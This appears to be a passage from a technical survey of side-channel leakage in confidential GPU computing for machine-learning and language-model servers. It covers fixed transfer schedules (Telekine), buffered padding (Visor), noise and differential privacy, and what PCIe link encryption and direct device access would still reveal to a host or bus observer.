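Hunt and colleagues trained three image classifiers with the MXNet machine-learning library and compared the running time with that of an unprotected local GPU. They added Telekine's parts one at a time:

| Parts in use | ResNet | InceptionV3 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU calls sent over a network | 10% slower | 6% slower | 13% slower |
| Network and encryption | 15% slower | 7% slower | 16% slower |
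| Network, encryption and fixed schedule | 19% slower | 10% slower | 22% slower |

The fixed schedule itself added only 3 to 6 percentage points to the slowdown. Graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest route on a road map, ran 18% to 29% slower on one GPU and 38% to 41% slower on two. The slowdown was greater with two GPUs because Telekine sends data from one GPU to the other through the customer's computer.

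Short jobs slowed down much more. Classifying a single image with ResNet took 273 milliseconds instead of 20, while a batch of 256 images took 1,195 milliseconds instead of 988. Training keeps the GPU busy for a long time between exchanges, so the waiting adds relatively little to the total time. A language model that returns a token every few milliseconds is closer to the single-image case.

These figures come from AMD GPUs with no confidential mode. Hunt and colleagues imitated part of that mode's overhead by decrypting the launch commands in the relay, and they simulated a network with a 10-millisecond round trip. In a confidential VM next to the GPU, the network delay would disappear, but the program would again run on a CPU whose memory accesses leak information.

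#### What the schedule reveals

A schedule that doesn't depend on the secret data won't leak that data, but it can still reveal the type of work. Telekine sent 512 launches every 15 milliseconds for MXNet and 32 for the graph algorithms, so a host could tell them apart. The host could not tell which model MXNet was training, because all three models used the same schedule. A customer who also wants to hide the type of work can choose a more general schedule and accept lower performance.

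The host may also learn the total running time. Hunt and colleagues let customers choose whether to disguise it, since total time revealed almost nothing about the image being classified. Total time matters more for a language model because longer answers take more steps. To hide the answer's length, a server would have to keep its schedule running after the answer ends and also pad the network traffic to the user.

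### Which of Telekine's requirements NVIDIA meets

Telekine needs several features from the GPU itself. NVIDIA's confidential mode has many of them:

| Requirement | NVIDIA's confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Encrypted commands in a protected order | Yes for unified memory; unconfirmed for CUDA |
| Proof of the GPU's identity and initial state | Yes, through attestation |
| Status registers closed to the host | Mostly |
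| Performance counters off | Yes, in full confidential mode |
| No other customer on the GPU at the same time | Yes, if one VM has the whole GPU |
| Unified memory off | No, but a program can avoid using it |
| Kernel completions hidden | Partly; most known signals are encrypted, but their timing may show |
| No-op launches | No public evidence of a special command |
| Commands taken from the queue at a fixed rate | No public evidence |

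The last two rows matter for timing. Telekine relies on the GPU to take commands at a steady rate, discard the no-ops and store the real launches internally, so that the host can't estimate kernel times from how fast the queue moves. A program on an NVIDIA GPU could launch empty kernels as no-ops, but they would normally wait behind the real kernels in the same stream.

NVIDIA has not promised to meet these timing requirements. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) adopts NVIDIA's threat model and describes side-channel attacks as outside that model.

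### Could a language-model server keep to a fixed schedule?

To illustrate their design, Hunt and colleagues give a schedule that moves 4 MB in each direction every 6 milliseconds and launches 16 kernels every 3 milliseconds:

4 MB ÷ 0.006 s ≈ 667 MB per second in each direction

16 ÷ 0.003 s ≈ 5,300 launches per second

We can compare this schedule and the one they used for MXNet with measurements by Asad and Grunseid on a confidential B200. Their vLLM server took 6.79 milliseconds to generate one token for each of eight requests, and they calculated that it submitted work to the GPU about 185 times in that time.

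| | Example schedule | MXNet schedule | Confidential B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in each direction | 667 MB/s | 33 MB/s | Up to about 10 GB/s |
| Time to copy 16 GB of weights | 24 seconds | 8 minutes | 1.6 seconds at full speed |
| Launches per second | 5,300 | 34,000 | About 27,000 needed |

Loading a model in 24 seconds is tolerable for a server that then runs for days. Some ordinary loaders, including vLLM's default, are slower. An operator could also use a fast schedule for loading and a slower one for serving. The switch between them would reveal to the host when loading ended, but the host can probably detect that anyway.

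Launches are a bigger obstacle. At 5,300 launches per second, the 185 submissions in a step take 35 milliseconds, so the server would run about five times slower. The MXNet schedule allows enough launches on average. A better solution is to record the whole step as one CUDA graph, which reduces the 185 submissions to a handful. Asad and Grunseid recommend this for speed alone, since each submission takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test, a full graph cut confidential mode's slowdown from 141% to 4%.

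**Waiting for the next slot** may add more overhead than either. If the GPU finishes a step after 6.79 milliseconds and results can leave only every 6 milliseconds, the tokens wait until the 12-millisecond slot. A server that needs them before it starts the next step would take at least 77% longer per step. With the MXNet schedule's 30-millisecond slots, each step would take more than four times as long. To avoid these delays, the operator would have to match the schedule to the model, but the schedule might then reveal roughly how fast the model runs.

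Bandwidth is hardly a constraint while the server generates text. A batch of 128 tokens needs 512 bytes, so nearly all of each 4 MB slot would be padding. Encrypting this padding on the CPU takes about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte, which uses roughly 13% of one core for both directions together. Slots of 64 KB would need far less CPU time and still hold the IDs of a 16,000-token prompt.

The schedule works poorly when the server moves its KV cache. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes a 65,000-token document whose cache takes up 33 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. Moving that cache takes about half a second on an ordinary PCIe link at 64 GB per second, but would take about 3.3 seconds at 10 GB per second and about 50 seconds on the example schedule.

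### How Visor hides the number of objects in a video

*Visor* (Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) sends less padding by letting real data wait in a buffer. It analyzes video from customers' cameras. The CPU cuts moving objects out of each frame, and a neural network on the GPU classifies them. If the CPU sent only these objects, the host could count them and learn, for example, when people were at home.

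The simplest defense is to choose a maximum number of objects, fill the empty places with dummies and classify all of them. This wastes GPU time, because most frames have far fewer objects than the maximum. Visor does the following instead:

1. The CPU extracts the maximum number of equal-sized objects from every frame, including dummies, and adds them to a circular buffer.
2. It sorts the buffer so that real objects leave first. The sorting method makes the same memory accesses whatever the buffer contains.
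3. At a fixed rate, such as once per frame, it sends a smaller fixed number of objects to the GPU.
4. New objects overwrite old dummies that are still in the buffer.

Poddar and colleagues set the number in step 3 to twice the average number of real objects. If a camera captured 3 objects per frame on average and 20 at most, the GPU would classify 6 per frame instead of 20. When a crowd walks past, the extra objects wait for the next frames. If the number is too low, they wait too long or new objects overwrite them.

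Visor's PCIe traffic stayed below 70 MB per second. The whole system ran 2 to 6 times slower than an unprotected version, but this figure includes data-oblivious video decoding and image processing on the CPU, so it is a poor measure of the slowdown from padding the GPU traffic alone. Visor also replaces neural network operations whose memory accesses depend on the image. It ran on Intel SGX, which protects individual programs rather than whole VMs, and on Graviton, a research design for a confidential GPU. Poddar and colleagues excluded attacks based on timing analysis, so Visor's protection is narrower than Telekine's.

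A language-model server could use the same idea by processing a fixed number of tokens per step and making extra requests wait. No published system from 2025 or 2026 appears to shape traffic between a CVM and an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode this way. Recent work on data-oblivious AI has focused on the CPU. *OTRO* protects the tokenizer. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks inside a TDX VM with memory accesses that don't depend on private values, and is 13 to 470 times faster than a general-purpose method. It doesn't use a GPU, and its threat model excludes timing attacks.

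### Cheaper measures that hide part of the signal

If a full schedule adds too much overhead, an operator can still remove some of the most informative signals. Nobody has tested the following measures against a host that watches a confidential GPU, so the estimates cover only their likely overhead, not their effectiveness.

#### Padding to size classes

A server could pad each copy to the next power of two in size. If prompts have between 1 and 32,768 tokens, an exact length can reveal up to 15 bits, but the padded size reveals at most 4. When sizes are spread evenly between consecutive powers of two, the padding adds a third to the traffic.

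Even stronger padding adds little time to small copies. Asad and Grunseid's transfer speeds imply that a 64 KB copy takes only about 4 microseconds longer than a 4 KB copy, so a server could pad every prompt to 64 KB. The host could still estimate a long prompt's length from how long the GPU takes to process it.

#### Fixed batch shapes

A server with room for 128 requests could always return 128 token IDs, filling the unused places with dummies. The host could then no longer tell from the size of the copy when a request joins or finishes. At this batch size, the dummies would add little computing time. The server would also have to pad its attention work, which grows with real conversations, and keep generating dummy tokens when it has no requests, which wastes electricity.

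*CipherGenome* (2026) applies padding to a mixture-of-experts model whose experts run on untrusted servers. Padding each layer, together with other changes to the system, reduced what an observer on those servers could learn about which experts were chosen to nearly the level of guessing. The system computes on encrypted data and doesn't use GPU confidential mode. On a confidential GPU, a similar leak could arise if the server kept some experts in the VM's memory and fetched them only when needed. Keeping all the experts on the GPU would avoid this leak.

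#### Loading weights in uniform blocks

A loader could pack a model's arrays into equal blocks and separate them again inside the GPU. Llama 3.1 8B has 15,316 MiB of weights, which fit in 240 blocks of 64 MiB with 0.3% padding. This would hide the sizes of the individual arrays from the host if the loader doesn't pause between arrays.

The number of blocks still reveals the model's total size to within 64 MiB. The loader could hide this by sending 80 GB for every model. At 10 GB per second this takes 8 seconds, a small delay at startup. The host might still learn the total from the VM's disk or network traffic.

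#### Keeping the KV cache on the GPU

If the server never moves the cache to the VM, the host can't measure it on the bus. But the cache then takes up GPU memory, which limits how many conversations the server can hold. When memory runs out, the server can delete a cache and compute it again later.

For Llama 3.1 8B, recomputing the cache may be no slower than moving it. The cache for 8,192 tokens is 1 GiB, which takes about 107 milliseconds to transfer at 10 GB per second. Recomputing it on a B300 at the speed Yin and Wang measured would take at least 84 milliseconds. For the 65,000-token document with Llama 3.1 405B, recomputing would take about 26 seconds at the computing speed in that example, compared with 3.3 seconds for the encrypted transfer. Recomputing also lengthens a step, so an observer could still roughly estimate the conversation's length from timing.

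#### Deliberate leaks

None of these partial measures would stop malicious software inside the VM from leaking secrets through the timing of its transfers. Song and colleagues showed that, outside confidential mode, two cooperating programs on different GPUs could communicate this way at 20 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send. A fixed schedule would block such a signal on the PCIe bus if the malicious software couldn't bypass the scheduler.

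### Why random noise averages out

Random delays are easier to add than a fixed schedule, but they become less effective with every observation. If each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* measurements has noise of

*σ* ÷ √*n*

Suppose that two models differ by 1 millisecond per step and the server adds random delays with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The attacker learns almost nothing from one step, but averaging over 1,600 steps reduces the noise to 0.25 milliseconds, which makes the difference clear. At 27 milliseconds per step, this takes 43 seconds. Doubling the noise would make the attacker wait four times as long, but would slow the server further. The delays also raise the average, but an attacker who knows the software can measure that effect on their own machine and subtract it.

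Noise better protects a secret that the attacker can observe only once, such as the length of one prompt. It protects the model's architecture poorly, because the architecture affects every step and the attacker can measure it repeatedly. Constant-time handling doesn't have this weakness, because repeated measurements of the same duration reveal nothing new.

A more careful approach is to decide in advance how much the traffic may reveal. NetShaper, a system for network traffic described in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, does this with *differential privacy*. For two possible secrets *a* and *b*, and any set of observations *O*, the system guarantees that

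P(*O* | *a*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*O* | *b*) + *δ*

Here *ε* limits how strongly the observations can favor one secret over the other, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. The operator can accept a larger *ε* to reduce padding. Leakage adds up over repeated observations. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, one observation can change the odds between two secrets by a factor of at most 1.11, but after 50 observations the limit is *e*⁵, or about 148. The operator would therefore have to limit the total leakage over the life of a secret, which may be months for a model's architecture.

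## What encrypted direct device access would change

The bounce buffer exists because the processor blocks GPU access to a confidential VM's private memory. Chip makers plan to lift this restriction for GPUs that first prove their identity to the VM. Such a GPU could read and write private memory directly, over a PCIe link that encrypts every packet. The host would lose its best way of observing the transfers, but encryption would not hide the packets' sizes and timing.

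### The standards and their roles

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) | Authenticates the device and sets up secure channels to it |
| TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) | Governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential VM |
| IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) | Encrypts PCIe packets and detects changes to them |
| Intel TDX Connect, AMD SEV-TIO | Let an accepted device access private memory |

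NVIDIA's driver already uses SPDM to agree on the master secret from which its 44 session keys are derived. TDISP is newer than SPDM. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes it as an optional extension to PCIe that took almost two years to develop. It combines IDE with an existing method for dividing one device among several VMs.

Gu and colleagues explain how a GPU would join a VM. The host starts the process, but two trusted security managers, one on the processor side and one inside the GPU, handle the checks. The processor's manager verifies the GPU's identity and firmware over SPDM, then passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU.

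The processor blocks the GPU from the VM's private pages until the VM accepts it. After that, Intel and AMD processors control access differently. On Intel, the TDX module, the trusted software that manages confidential VMs, translates the GPU's addresses to private memory, and the IOMMU enforces that translation. On AMD, the IOMMU keeps a secure table of devices and checks each device's permissions against it.

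Acceptance also creates a risk for the VM. A flaw in the GPU's firmware does not expose the VM's private memory today, but with direct access it could.

### One copy without a bounce buffer

NVIDIA has not published the steps of a direct transfer, but the standards suggest how a program would copy model weights to the GPU:

1. The program calls the usual copy function, and the driver gives a copy engine the address of the weights in private memory.
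2. The copy engine sends read requests over PCIe. Each packet has a marker, the T-bit, which identifies it as trusted traffic.
3. The IOMMU checks that this GPU may access this VM's memory and translates the address.
4. The memory controller decrypts the weights with the VM's key, and the processor's PCIe hardware encrypts them again for the link.
5. The GPU's PCIe hardware decrypts and checks the packets, and the copy engine writes the weights into protected GPU memory.

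| | Bounce buffer | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| What encrypts data going to the GPU | Software in the VM | PCIe hardware |
| Where the ciphertext waits | Shared memory | Nowhere; it exists only on the link |
| Addresses in the PCIe packets | The bounce buffer | The VM's private memory |
| Size of each encrypted piece | Up to about 517 KB on a B200 | One PCIe packet or a small group |

The main benefit would be faster transfers. With one CUDA context on a B300, Yin and Wang measured 11.26 GB per second to the GPU in confidential mode and 55.48 GB per second with the mode off. Direct access might recover most of the difference, although nobody has published a measurement on a confidential NVIDIA GPU. IDE adds a 12-byte authentication code, an overhead of 4.7% for a packet carrying 256 bytes of data. Cadence, which sells tools for testing chip designs, notes that hardware can send one code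 for a group of packets, which would reduce the overhead to 2.3% for groups of two.

Faster transfers would give an observer less time to measure each one. At these speeds, a 32 MiB weight matrix from Llama 3.1 8B would cross in 0.6 milliseconds instead of 3 milliseconds. Copies could also overlap again, because the CPU would no longer have to encrypt each one before the program continues. An observer might then find it harder to tell where one array ends and the next begins.

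Direct access could also protect the headers that the driver leaves in plaintext. Gu and colleagues warn that developers using a staging buffer have to decide which data to protect and may miss some. IDE covers both control and data traffic, so NVIDIA could keep the GSP queues in private memory and let the link encrypt everything sent between them and the GPU. SEC2's inability to encrypt would matter less for the same reason. Moving the queues would require changes to the driver, though, and any structure left in shared memory would still be readable.

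### Which packet fields stay readable

A PCIe packet has a header and, usually, data. IDE encrypts the data. PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header as well, to prevent side-channel attacks that use header information (Chhabriya, 2024, *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe*).

Partial header encryption can hide two things in a memory request. One is the lower part of the address, and the other is the set of *byte enables*, which show which bytes count in the first and last 4-byte words. The system chooses how much of the address to hide:

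| Address bits hidden | Location visible to within |
|---|---|
| None | 4 bytes |
| 2 to 17 | 256 KiB |
| 2 to 25 | 64 MiB |
| 2 to 33 | 16 GiB |
| 2 to 41 | 4 TiB |

The second column follows from the number of hidden bits. At the strongest setting, all the memory in a typical server fits inside one 4 TiB range, so the address reveals almost nothing.

The fields needed to route and process a packet stay readable. A switch between the CPU and the GPU needs some of them to forward the packet, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that any such switch must be able to pass IDE traffic through. Chhabriya does not list packet length among the encrypted fields, so it almost certainly stays visible. Even if the length field were hidden, an observer could measure how much of the link each packet takes up.

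Hiding the byte enables makes the length uncertain by up to about six bytes. This would not hide a server's batch size, because PCIe counts length in 4-byte words, and 128 four-byte token IDs still appear as 128 words.

Neither Chhabriya nor Cadence describes a feature that pads packets to a common size or sends dummy data when the program is idle. Synopsys, which sells an IDE module for PCIe 6 chips, lists the module's protections as confidentiality, integrity and replay protection, none of which requires hiding the amount of traffic. PCIe 6.0 can also carry packets inside fixed-size units called *flits*, but these don't hide packet lengths, because the headers inside are readable and include each packet's length. Packets grouped under one authentication code also remain separate.

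It is unclear whether Blackwell GPUs would support partial header encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention IDE but not this option. Yin and Wang's RTX Pro 6000 system uses PCIe 5, but the option was introduced in PCIe 6.0.

### What host software would still see

The host would lose the most. It could no longer compare snapshots of the buffer, count the pieces of a copy or catch the VM's writes by blocking shared pages. The GPU could write its completion markers to private memory too, where the host can't watch them change. What remains is less certain:

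| Signal | With direct access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext in the bounce buffer | Gone | Documented |
| Plaintext queue headers | Gone if NVIDIA moves the queues to private memory | Inferred |
| Interrupts | Probably still visible when the program uses them | Inferred from the current path |
| Counters of PCIe traffic | Probably still available | Inferred |
| Address-translation activity | Possibly visible | Inferred |

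The source for the documented row is *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential VMs, which states that data from an accepted device no longer passes through shared pages.

**Traffic counters** are probably the host's best substitute for the buffer. Server processors commonly count the data crossing each PCIe port to help administrators find bottlenecks, and encryption does not prevent this. If the counters stay on, a host could measure the size of a model as it loads. By reading the counters every millisecond, it might also detect the burst at the end of each generation step. The burst would include commands and other small transfers, so the host would have trouble isolating the 512 bytes of token IDs to calculate the batch size.

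Processor makers could close this gap by turning off the counters for a port that serves a confidential VM, as NVIDIA does with the counters inside its GPUs. Gu and colleagues mention no such measure in their description of TDX Connect and SEV-TIO.

Address translation might let the host roughly estimate how much memory a transfer touches, since a transfer over more pages needs more lookups. An Intel host might also try to block private pages, as in the TDXRay attack on the tokenizer, and wait for the GPU to access one. Nobody has tested this. A blocked page might make the transfer fail, which the customer would notice.

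Direct access would not stop TDXRay itself or hide the VM's network traffic from the host.

### What a bus analyzer could gain

An observer with a bus analyzer would lose very little, because they already see only encrypted data. They would find the size of a copy by adding up the lengths of its packets. A 32 MiB matrix would need 131,072 packets with 256 bytes of data each, and the observer would have to use pauses or address jumps to find where the matrix ends.

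Without partial header encryption, the observer could also learn the address of the program's own buffer, because packets would contain it instead of the address of a bounce buffer that the driver reuses for unrelated data.

Suppose a server moves one conversation's KV cache to the VM's memory and fetches it back ten minutes later. The ciphertext would be different, but the addresses could be the same. The observer could recognize the returning conversation, even among others of equal length. Hiding address bits 2 to 17 would not prevent this for a 1 GiB cache, because the observer would still see which 4,096 blocks of 256 KiB it covers, but the strongest setting probably would. This is an inference from the packet format and how servers store the cache, and no one has demonstrated it.

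Chhabriya doesn't list the T-bit among the encrypted fields. If it stays readable, an observer might also use it to separate the confidential VM's packets from other traffic on a shared link, which would replace some of the sorting that Hermes did by content.

### What a co-tenant could gain

A co-tenant could still detect contention on a shared PCIe switch or memory controller. Direct access might make the cross-GPU attack by Song and colleagues easier, because the attack's signal depends on how many pages the victim's GPU writes to. A GPU that writes results straight into private memory would probably touch more pages than one that reuses a bounce buffer. Large memory pages could offset the increase, but no one has tested the attack with direct access.

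Asad and Grunseid point out that if the network card also supports TDISP, it could again exchange data directly with the GPU. A server that sends KV caches to another machine would then avoid the bounce buffers at both ends. An observer on the link to the network card could still measure the size of each cache, and the transfer might compete with other customers' traffic at a shared switch.

### Deployment as of December 2026

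NVIDIA's confidential GPUs still appear to use bounce buffers. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present direct access as an alternative for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the paper they place it "in the future". They do not list it as an option for Hopper, so H100 customers will probably not get it.

| Date | Evidence | Status |
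|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 | Bounce buffer in every supported mode |
| February 2026 | Linux 6.19 | First support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication |
| 2026 | Notes for driver 590, cited by Gu and colleagues | Bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell |
| May 2026 | Yin and Wang, B300 with driver 595.58.03 | GPU cannot read private memory |
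| June 2026 | Asad and Grunseid, B200 with driver 595.71.05 | TDISP support "not yet shipping on this stack" |

There is no public evidence that the August 2026 driver, 595.91.07, enables direct access. NVIDIA's performance post, based on the same driver version Asad and Grunseid used, still lists reduced CPU–GPU bandwidth as a drawback of confidential mode. In October 2026, *CVM-Store*, a paper on encrypted storage for confidential VMs, described TDISP as not yet widely commercially available.

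The hardware seems to be ahead of the software. An undated article, IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, describes Intel's Xeon 6 processors and NVIDIA's confidential computing hardware as ready for TDX Connect once the software matures. *AMD SEV-SNP* reports that current AMD processors support Trusted I/O, but that the device and the VM's software must also support it for it to work. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux developers plan to add the missing parts in later releases. On AMD, a customer can check for the feature in the VM's attestation report.

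NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, may need a separate analysis. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls the architecture its third generation of confidential computing. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs, encrypts every bus. NVLink, not PCIe, connects the rack's CPUs to its GPUs, so the rules for PCIe headers do not apply to that connection. This encryption would hide the data, but an observer might still measure the amount and timing of the traffic unless NVIDIA also disguises them.
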